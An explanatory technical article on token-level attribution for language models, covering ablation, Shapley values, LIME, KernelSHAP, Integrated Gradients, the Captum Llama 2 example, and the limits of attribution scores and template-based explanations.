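# Token-level attribution and template-based explanations for large language models

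## What attribution scores and explanation templates are

Token-level attribution explains a language model's output by giving each piece of the input a score for how much it contributed. Engineers can work with these scores directly, but a salesperson or loan applicant usually cannot, so deployed systems turn them into sentences. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application. The simplest tool for turning scores into sentences is an explanation template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills with the highest-scoring words or values.

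Machine learning researchers use "attribution" for other things too. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates attribution to the input from attribution to training data and to internal parts of the model, such as neurons. Attribution to training data concerns which training examples shaped a model's answer, and the most direct test is to leave an example out and retrain the model. Token-level attribution concerns only the text given to the trained model and requires no retraining.

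### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens: "Is", "this", "the", "Kr", "usty", "Kr", "ab" and the question mark. The model uses these to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5) comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

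In the blog's example the likeliest next token was "No", at about 36%. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of such a figure, here −1.018. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero the likelier the token. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$,

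$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. Take the three-token answer "No, this". The table gives its log-probability for the full question and for the question without the word "Krusty". Apart from the 36%, the probabilities are invented.

| Answer token | Full question: probability | Log-probability | Without "Krusty": probability | Log-probability | Difference |
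|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.36 | −1.02 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| "," | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| "this" | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| Whole answer | 0.16 | −1.82 | 0.05 | −2.92 | 1.10 |

The 1.10 in the corner is an attribution score for "Krusty". Converted to ordinary probability, it means the word makes this answer about three times as likely.

### What a score refers to

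An attribution score is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to a chosen output, relative to a chosen baseline input. In the table, the baseline is the question with "Krusty" removed. A positive score means that the part raised the log-probability of the output compared with the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. A part can contain several tokens, as "Krusty" contains two. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recommends grouping tokens when the split would make no sense to a reader, as when a tokenizer breaks "spending" into "sp" and "ending".

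Both halves of the table score the same output, "No, this", even if the model would have written something else after the shortened question. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that letting the model write a new answer would be a different experiment. He argues more broadly that a score for a generative model has no fixed meaning until the analyst names five things: the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, the target output, the process that generated it, and which inputs may receive a share.

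That last item matters because a model's own earlier words are part of its input when it picks the next one. Nguyen gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into French. If every token can receive a share, most of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written and which makes an adjective likely. Limiting the shares to prompt tokens moves the score to "black". Nguyen measured the same effect on 120 factual questions with one model and one gradient method. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question received 25%. Someone who read those scores as an account of the prompt would wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. Using probability instead of log-probability also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.47, where 1 means the same order.

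Analysts compute scores in three main ways. Perturbation methods change parts of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Shapley values, a well-known refinement, average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Attention methods take the scores from the attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token's representation draws on every other token. Perturbation works without access to the model's internals but can take hundreds of runs for one short prompt, whereas a single run produces the attention weights.

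### Deleting, masking and replacing

Causal influence is the change in output that a stated intervention on the input produces. The analyst has to state the intervention because there are several ways to remove a word, and each tests something different. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the example "He is a green hand", meaning a beginner. Deleting "green" leaves "He is a hand", which is barely English. Masking replaces "green" with a placeholder token, which still signals to the model that a word belongs there. Replacing "green" with "hired" gives "He is a hired hand", a natural sentence with a different meaning. If the analyst asks a model after each change whether the man needs training, the three resulting scores for "green" may differ.

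The same paper chooses masking on the grounds that the placeholder removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Whether that is true depends on how the model was trained. BERT, an older model, was trained to fill in masked words, so a placeholder is a normal input for it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ways of removing words from movie reviews, using the model's remaining accuracy as a sign of how much each method disrupted it. With BERT, overwriting a word's internal representation with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did.

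Models that write text from left to right have no such training, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found that masking works very badly for some of them. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in movie-review sentences and counted a result as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For a general-purpose version of Google's small Gemma model, masking made 93% to 99% of the sentences unnatural. Deletion made 20% to 81% unnatural, depending on which attribution method had picked the words, and replacements written by a second language model made 1% to 11% unnatural. For a version of Gemma trained further on the review task, no treatment made more than 2.3% of the sentences unnatural. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods by quality, the ranking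 for this further-trained model was much the same however they removed the words. For the general-purpose model, the ranking depended heavily on the kind of removal, and only the fluent replacements gave rankings that agreed with one another.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a weakness in a form of fluent replacement that has BERT guess a substitute for each word. A highly predictable word always scores near zero, whatever its real importance. In "a complete waste of time", for instance, BERT almost always guesses "time" for the last word, so the replacement leaves the phrase unchanged. Pham, Bui and colleagues also found no evidence, across six metrics and three datasets, that the method beats plain deletion.

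Attribution scores can vary even between replacements of the same kind. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced each of twelve tokens in a prompt twice, both times with a random token of the same kind (such as one unused letter for another), and ranked the twelve each time by how much the output changed. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.59 to 0.71 across nine sets of prompts. A score based on a single replacement therefore depends considerably on which token is drawn, and the obvious remedy is to average over several replacements.

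*DeltaTrace* (2026) deals with the ambiguity by defining the score in terms of a specific intervention. The method replaces the internal representation of chosen prompt tokens with that of the end-of-text marker, keeps the model's response fixed, and divides the change in the response's score among those tokens. The signed shares add up to the whole change, a property called completeness. They describe only the effect of this replacement, so a user who wants to know what "hired" would have done in place of "green" has to run that experiment separately.

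### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

People call an explanation good for at least three largely unrelated reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

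Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours words in the input to show which ones mattered. When the model's answer is correct, the system colours random content words; when the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users would trust the sensible-looking displays more and so make better decisions. The displays for correct answers are plausible but entirely unfaithful, because the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system would still score well in a study that measured only users' performance. In a more serious case, a judge sees a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst outcome of all. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

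Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measure it in two rounds. A predictor, in their case another language model, sees a passage, a question and the model's answer, and guesses how the model will answer a different question about the passage. It then guesses again with the explanation, and the measure is the gain in accuracy. An explanation can be faithful without improving these predictions. For example, it may be true that "Krusty" raised the chance of "No, this", but knowing that doesn't help predict what the model will answer when someone asks for the opening hours.

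Measuring an explanation's plausibility, faithfulness or simulatability does not measure the other two, though evaluators often act as if it did. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for simulatability, notes that plausibility tests often reward explanations for resembling human ones and disregard faithfulness.

### From score to sentence

Hong and Roth's templates are very simple. One begins "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are" and ends with two gaps. Suppose deletion gives these invented scores for the Krusty Krab question: "Krusty" 1.10, the question mark 0.55, "this" 0.40, "Is" 0.05, "the" 0.02 and "Krab" −0.65. A program sorts the list and fills the gaps with the top two tokens, "Krusty" and "?". The designer may find the question mark unhelpful and exclude punctuation, in which case the program prints "Krusty" and "this" instead. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni,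 Amir and colleagues, 2025) also excludes punctuation from its attribution scores, to keep them on meaningful words.

An explanation produced this way can be wrong in its scores, in its choice of what to mention, or in its wording. A score may be inaccurate, or it may accurately measure the effect of an intervention that the reader would never think of. If tokens had been masked instead of deleted, "this" might have ranked first.

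The choice of which tokens to mention can mislead even when every score is right. "Krab" counted against the answer more than "this" counted for it, but a template that lists only the highest scores omits it. Somebody left out the question mark because they thought it would look odd, which makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. A template with two gaps also names two tokens whether the third-highest score is negligible or nearly tied with the second.

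The template phrase "most important" leaves out the baseline and the size and sign of the scores. Hong and Roth's template for whole sentences opens with "The model mainly relies on", which is a stronger claim, since the two highest scores in a long passage may be a small part of the total. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports that people often take "important" to mean that changing a high-scoring word should alter the output more than changing a low-scoring one. Scores from gradients or attention weights do not measure that directly, so the template can turn them into an untested causal claim. Some systems have a second language model write the sentence, which makes it more fluent but may add claims the scores do not support.

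Readers also distort the explanations they receive. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with words coloured at random strengths, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Although the colour showed the answer directly, the 7,500 ratings also varied with word length, sentence length and the emotional charge of the word, and short words tended to get lower ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, so part of the distortion was visual, and a template sentence may avoid that part. Schuff and colleagues also expect readers to judge a model by analogy with their own minds and to discount a punctuation mark, for example, even when the explanation gives it a high score. Readers might still not believe the explanation if the question mark were put back into the sentence.

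## Removing words from a prompt: the Captum example

The most direct way to test whether a word in a prompt matters is to remove it and run the model again. A tutorial for Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods, does this with Meta's chat model Llama 2. (The text refers to the 7-billion-parameter version, but the code loads the 13-billion-parameter one.) The prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the model continues with "travel, golf, and hiking".

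The tutorial starts with feature ablation, which scores each part of the prompt as the Krusty Krab table scored "Krusty", by the change in an answer's log-probability when that part alone is missing. Let $D$ be the set of all parts, and let $f(S)$ be the log-probability of the answer when only the parts in $S$ keep their original wording. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

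The tutorial first runs Captum on the answer "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." The prompt has 18 tokens and the answer has 15, so Captum returns 18 scores for the answer as a whole and a 15 × 18 grid of scores for the effect of each prompt token on each answer token. The tutorial shows the grid as a heat map. Most of the scores are positive, meaning that removing almost any prompt token makes the answer less likely. According to the tutorial, this is expected when the model is confident in the answer. But the user supplied this answer, and the model had just written a different one. Captum can compute scores for any answer, so the heat map alone doesn't show whether the model would have written this one.

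### Choosing the parts and their replacements

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", which is another reason to group tokens. Even the whole word is too small a part, since removing it leaves Dave living in "Coast, FL". Captum therefore lets the user write the prompt as a template with gaps, such as "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include". The user fills the gaps with "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and each of the five gets one score. The fixed words, such as "lives in", stay in every version of the prompt and cannot receive a score, so the user decides in advance which parts of the prompt the method can identify as important.

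Captum produces altered prompts by filling the gaps in this input template before the model runs, whereas an explanation template presents the finished scores.

By default, Captum removes part of a prompt without putting anything in its place. Without the name, the prompt begins "lives in Palm Coast" and has no subject. Users can avoid this by supplying replacements, such as the tutorial's "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The replacements also change what the scores mean. With no replacement, the score for "Palm Coast" measures the effect of naming the city at all, whereas with "Seattle" it measures the effect of naming Palm Coast instead of Seattle. When "Seattle" was the replacement, "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The hiking result may be due as much to Seattle, which has mountains nearby, as to Palm Coast, and a replacement city in Kansas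 might have given a different result.

The user can supply several replacements for each gap so that the scores depend less on any single one. The tutorial lists four pairs of name and pronoun, two pairs of city and state, and five occupations, which makes 40 combinations. Captum draws from these at random, and the tutorial averages the scores over three trials. The tutorial also has Captum replace the city together with the state and the name together with the pronoun, which avoids mismatches such as Seattle, Florida, and leaves three parts to score.

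### Two clues with the same information

Feature ablation can miss a part of the prompt that matters. In the tutorial's hypothetical example, a model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Dave is a lawyer and lives in Palm Coast, so removing either fact alone changes nothing, and both score zero.

Suppose a prompt contains two such clues, A and B. The answer has a log-probability of −5 with neither clue and −1 with either or both. Ablation gives each clue a score of −1 − (−1) = 0. Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout among players, are computed by adding the clues one at a time to the prompt without them. Whichever clue comes first raises the log-probability by 4, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each clue a score of 2, and the scores sum to 4, the whole difference between the prompt with both clues and the prompt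 with neither.

A user who wants to know whether she can shorten the prompt by deleting A needs the ablation score. She can delete A, but it would be a mistake to then delete B because it also scored zero. Someone who wants to know how much the clues contributed together, and how to divide the credit, needs the Shapley values. But a Shapley value of 2 does not measure the effect of any single change to the prompt, because adding or removing one clue changes the log-probability by either 4 or 0.

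In the second row of this table, the answer becomes likely only when the prompt contains both clues. Shapley values also hide this dependence, which ablation reveals.

| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Ablation score of each clue | Shapley value of each clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | −5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| The model needs both | −5 | −5 | −5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

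The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although deleting A is harmless in the first and ruins the answer in the second. The ablation scores distinguish the two cases, but in the second row they sum to 8, twice the difference being explained. Researchers have also proved more general results about what Shapley values cannot show.

### Computing Shapley values

With $n$ parts, the general formula is

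$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that part $i$ makes when the parts in $S$ are already in place. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$.

Captum's exact version tries every order, which takes $n \times n!$ runs of the model, where a run means scoring the answer once for one version of the prompt. The documentation page *Shapley Value Sampling* recommends the exact version only for fewer than seven parts, and notes that $2^n$ runs would be enough, since many orders produce the same versions of the prompt. The sampled version draws a random order, adds the parts one by one and records each change in the score, repeating the process 25 times by default. The average change for each part is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.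 For five parts, sampling 25 orders takes 125 runs, while a program that stored its results could compute the exact values in 32.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model with a simpler one, as Captum's *Lime* describes. A program creates many versions of the prompt with random parts missing and scores the answer for each. It describes every version by a list $z$, with a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each that is missing. Then it looks for weights $w$ that make a linear formula fit the results as closely as possible:

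$$\min_w \sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl[f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr]^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to versions that resemble the original prompt, and $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. For the prompt in which either clue is enough, fitting the formula to all four versions with equal influence and no penalty again gives A and B a score of 2 each. The fitted formula predicts log-probabilities of −4, −2, −2 and 0, where the true values are −5, −1, −1 and −1. It is off by 1 every time because a sum of separate effects cannot represent "either is enough". A large misfit of this kind is a sign that the parts interact, but the analyst won't see it if the program reports only the scores.

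KernelSHAP is a form of LIME that chooses the influence of each version so that the weights approximate Shapley values. For a version with $k$ of $n$ parts present, Captum's *KernelShap* gives the influence as

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{k\,(n-k)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

When a prompt has five parts, a version that keeps one or four of them gets a weight of 0.2, and a version that keeps two or three gets 0.067. Nearly empty or nearly complete prompts therefore count three times as much, because they show most clearly what a part does alone and what changes when it is removed.

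The next table compares the methods. Its counts come from Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* and exclude the single run on the unchanged or fully replaced prompt. The last column comes from Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*.

| Method | Runs for $n$ parts | Five parts | 18 tokens | Score for each answer token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | $n$ | 5 | 18 | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | $n \times n!$ | 600 | About $10^{17}$ | Yes |
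| Sampled Shapley values, 25 orders | $25n$ | 125 | 450 | Yes |
| LIME | Chosen by the user | – | – | No |
| KernelSHAP | Chosen by the user | – | – | No |

The KernelSHAP page gives the default number of runs as 25 in the code and 50 in the description. For LIME, the default in another library, Interpreto, is 100. Each run can be slow because Captum by default computes the answer's tokens one at a time, as the model does when it generates text. Captum can also process them all in a single pass, which is faster but may change the numbers slightly.

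### The scores for Dave's hobbies

Miglani and colleagues report numerical results for the Dave prompt with the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They used sampled Shapley values and replaced words in the prompt with alternatives such as "Sarah," "Boston" and "engineer."

| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
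| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

These are differences in log-probability, so the 1.08 means "Palm Coast" made golf about three times as likely as the replacement cities did, on average over the orders. "Dave" and "His" together doubled the probability of golf and halved that of cooking. Miglani and colleagues call such associations potentially biased. One of their two replacement pairs was "John" and "His", so comparing only with "Sarah" and "Her" would probably show a larger gap.

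The scores for hiking and cooking are conditional on the hobbies listed before them. The model computes the probability of "hiking" given text that includes "playing golf", so −0.88 is the effect of Palm Coast on hiking as a second hobby. Its effect on hiking as the first hobby could be different.

Miglani and colleagues also give the effect of "Palm Coast" on each word of the answer: −0.20 for "playing", 1.08 for "golf", −0.89 for "hiking", −0.05 for "and" and −0.27 for "cooking". These add up to −0.33, so naming Palm Coast made the complete answer somewhat less likely even though it tripled the probability of "golf". An explanation template that used the highest score in the table might print "The model suggested golf mainly because Dave lives in Palm Coast." That describes one cell fairly, but it omits that the comparison was with Seattle and Boston, and that naming Palm Coast made the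 rest of the answer less likely. LIME and KernelSHAP would have produced only the total, and a sentence based on it would have listed Palm Coast as a reason against the answer.

The parts of a prompt being scored can be much longer than a word. In another test, Miglani and colleagues asked a model whether a favourable film review was positive or negative, and put four labelled example reviews before the question. All four examples lowered the log-probability of "Positive", by 0.04 to 0.28, and the only one labelled positive lowered it the most. The program also inserts an introductory line, which the user did not choose to score, whenever the prompt contains any example. The Shapley calculation attributes that line's effect to whichever example it adds first, so every example's score includes a share of it.

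### Larger parts for programming tasks

Other researchers have built tools that use units larger than a token. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves, and participants in its study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods. One of the two was MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues designed for answers based on a supplied context (*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*).

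FeatureSHAP automates the grouping for software developers. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on writing code from a description and on summarising code in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2026). A language model first splits the description into requirements, or a parser splits the code into statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes some of these parts, has the model generate a new output and measures how similar it is to the original output. It calculates Shapley values from the similarities and scales them to sum to 1. Since FeatureSHAP needs only the text of the outputs, it works with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities. Its scores measure how each part affects the similarity between outputs, while Captum's measure the effect on the probability of one fixed answer.

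The scores depend on where the splitter places the boundaries. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each description, and on average 86% of the runs produced the most common division. They also compared its boundaries with ones that one of them had drawn by hand for 400 descriptions. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the language model scored 0.12 and splitting at full stops scored 0.26.

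One test of fidelity inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. It included only cases where the output stayed exactly the same, so the inserted sentence should score about zero. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave the sentence 1% to 5% of the total attribution on average. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores single tokens, gave it 4% to 10%, and random scoring gave it 16% to 19%.

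This is a weak test because it shows only that FeatureSHAP gives a low score to a useless sentence. Its ranking of the useful parts could still be wrong. The comparison left out plain feature ablation, which would have scored a perfect zero because deleting the inserted sentence restores a prompt already known to give the same output. In a harder version, Vitale and colleagues inserted a requirement from another task and added a language model to the comparison, which guessed the scores from the prompt and output. In three of the eight combinations of model and task, the guessed scores for the inserted text were lower on average than FeatureSHAP's. A method can evidently do well on this test by identifying text that doesn't belong, without measuring anything about the model it is supposed to explain.

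The savings in time and money are clearer. For code writing, FeatureSHAP needed about seven altered prompts per explanation, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, an explanation took about 15 seconds instead of 51 and cost about $0.002 instead of $0.015. However, seven parts can form 128 combinations, so a method that tries only about seven altered prompts can hardly detect redundant clues, and detecting them was the reason for using Shapley values.

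Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, whom they call practitioners. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. Each saw six explanations that highlighted parts of the input according to their scores. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. For faithfulness, the researchers asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones. Participants could not see inside the model or rerun it, so they could only compare the highlighting with their own opinion, and their faithfulness ratings therefore measure plausibility. The survey had no comparison group without highlighting. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

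### Plausible words in place of gaps

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a whole requirement can leave a prompt unlike anything a user would write. The model's output may then change because the prompt is unnatural as well as because information is missing, and the two effects cannot be separated from the score. Captum users have to think of sensible replacements themselves, which is practical for five gaps but not for every token in a long prompt.

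Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, have RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, supply the replacements automatically. Their method scores a prompt for one answer token at a time:

1. Give every prompt token a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
3. Measure the fall in the probability of the answer token, $\Delta p$.
4. Add $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the scores of the others.
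5. Repeat until the answer token stays among the model's three likeliest predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the lowest-scoring 70% of the prompt.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.36 to 0.06, each replaced token gains 0.62 and each of the others loses 0.62. Over many rounds, the tokens whose replacement lowers the probability most get the highest scores. Finally, the program converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. This removes the minus signs, so a word that made the answer less likely, as "Palm Coast" did for hiking, would look merely unimportant.

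Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They measured how much the model's predictions changed when they blurred the high-scoring tokens, and how little they changed when they blurred the low-scoring ones. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods. Those seven were gradient methods, attention methods and LIME. They did not include feature ablation, so the result doesn't show that replacing tokens with plausible alternatives is better than deleting them.

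Zhao and Shan's appendix gives some reason to doubt that more natural prompts produce more faithful scores. They also ran ReAGent with random words from the vocabulary in place of RoBERTa's predictions. The random words did better for all six models on the test of high-scoring tokens, and for four of them on the test of low-scoring tokens. RoBERTa's main advantage was speed. It took 108 to 364 rounds on average, while random words took more than 3,000. The extra rounds may account for part of the random version's success.

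A fluent replacement also has the weakness that Pham and colleagues found with BERT: the second model may guess the original word, so that nothing changes. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do without a second model and without any single replacement. They compare the probability of the answer $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its average over every token $v$ that could have stood in position $i$:

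$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)\; P(v \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of } p)}.$$

The second factor in the sum is the model's estimate of how well each token fits the surrounding text, so nonsensical prompts get little weight. The sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, so calculating it in full takes a lot of computation. A predictable token still scores close to zero, but here that follows from the definition, because the score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. For example, hardly any token except "m" makes sense between "Pal" and "Coast", so "m" would score close to zero however strongly Palm Coast suggests golf.

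## Gradient scores and the proof of their limits

Perturbation methods run the model again for every altered prompt, while gradient methods avoid most of those runs. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Software can compute the gradients for a whole prompt, however long, in one backward pass through the network, a calculation also used to adjust the model during training.

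A word cannot change slightly, but the numbers that represent it can. The model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a list that usually runs to thousands of numbers. Let $e_{i,d}$ be the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and let $F$ be the output under study, such as the log-probability of the answer. The simplest score of this kind, gradient times input, is

$$s_i = \sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,d}}.$$

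The formula comes from linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Each input therefore contributes exactly its weight times its value. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weight, but it is only valid very close to the actual input.

### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example of how gradient scores can go wrong. A model has one input and the output $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0. Yet raising $x$, the only input, from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Much the same happens when a language model is almost certain of its answer, because a small change to any one word hardly changes the answer's probability.

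Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores for all inputs always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

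A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With only five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the true difference in output, and to add points if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

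For text, the program applies the formula to every number in a token's embedding and adds up the results. The usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is not a valid input. They defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. The points between zero and the embedding of "Krusty" do not correspond to words either, so the score averages the model's behaviour over inputs that never appeared in training. An analyst can use a real word as the baseline, for example to compare "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", but the points in between still do not correspond to words. The probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging over actual tokens.

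The scores can still be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores linked "how many" to numeric answers, as expected, but also linked the name "Charles" to yes/no questions. A developer could test whether the model relies on the name by changing it.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the total differently. For example, the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes all of this increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, whereas Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

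### Opposite behaviours with the same score

When a function has only one input, completeness alone fixes that input's score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The function's values at other points don't affect the score. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both give a score of 1 at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0.

| | $f(x) = x$ | $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
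| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at $x = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output at the input, $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output at $x = 1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at $x = 1$ | 1 | −1 |

Both models get a score of 1, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who reads the positive score as "more of this would help" is right about $f$ but wrong about $g$, and cannot tell from the score which model they have.

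In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that a model can behave one way near the input and another way farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If the class contained only straight lines, the theorem would not apply, and a score of 1 in the example would correctly indicate a slope of 1.

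Under these assumptions, the scores can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The theorem applies to questions such as whether the output rises or falls near the input, whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature, and what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision.

The proof uses the fact that a model can be changed far from the input without affecting its behavior close to it. Suppose we want to change a feature's score from $r$ to $s$. We add to the model a correction that depends only on this feature, is zero everywhere near the input, and equals $r - s$ at the baseline. By completeness, the correction's scores sum to $0 - (r - s) = s - r$. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign this whole sum to the one feature that the correction uses. By linearity, the feature's new score is $r + (s - r) = s$, even though the model behaves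 exactly as it did before near the input.

Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. After correction, two models can have identical scores even though the output of one rises with the feature and the output of the other falls. Any rule that turns scores into verdicts must then treat both models alike. If it returns "rises" with probability $p$, it is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling model with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities always sum to 1, as they would if a person ignored the scores and tossed a coin, fair or biased.

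### What the theorem leaves intact

This worst-case result guarantees that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training often produces them. On ordinary models, a positive score may well go with a rising output most of the time, but a user who has only the scores cannot check whether their model is ordinary.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user wants to know, and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this direct approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the example, one extra run at $x = 1.1$ is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. To find out whether another Florida town would also suggest golf in the Dave prompt, a user should try the names of several Florida towns. The score for "Palm Coast" doesn't show this because it came from a comparison with Seattle and Boston. The direct approach does require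 new runs for each new question, while a single set of scores can seemingly be reused for all of them.

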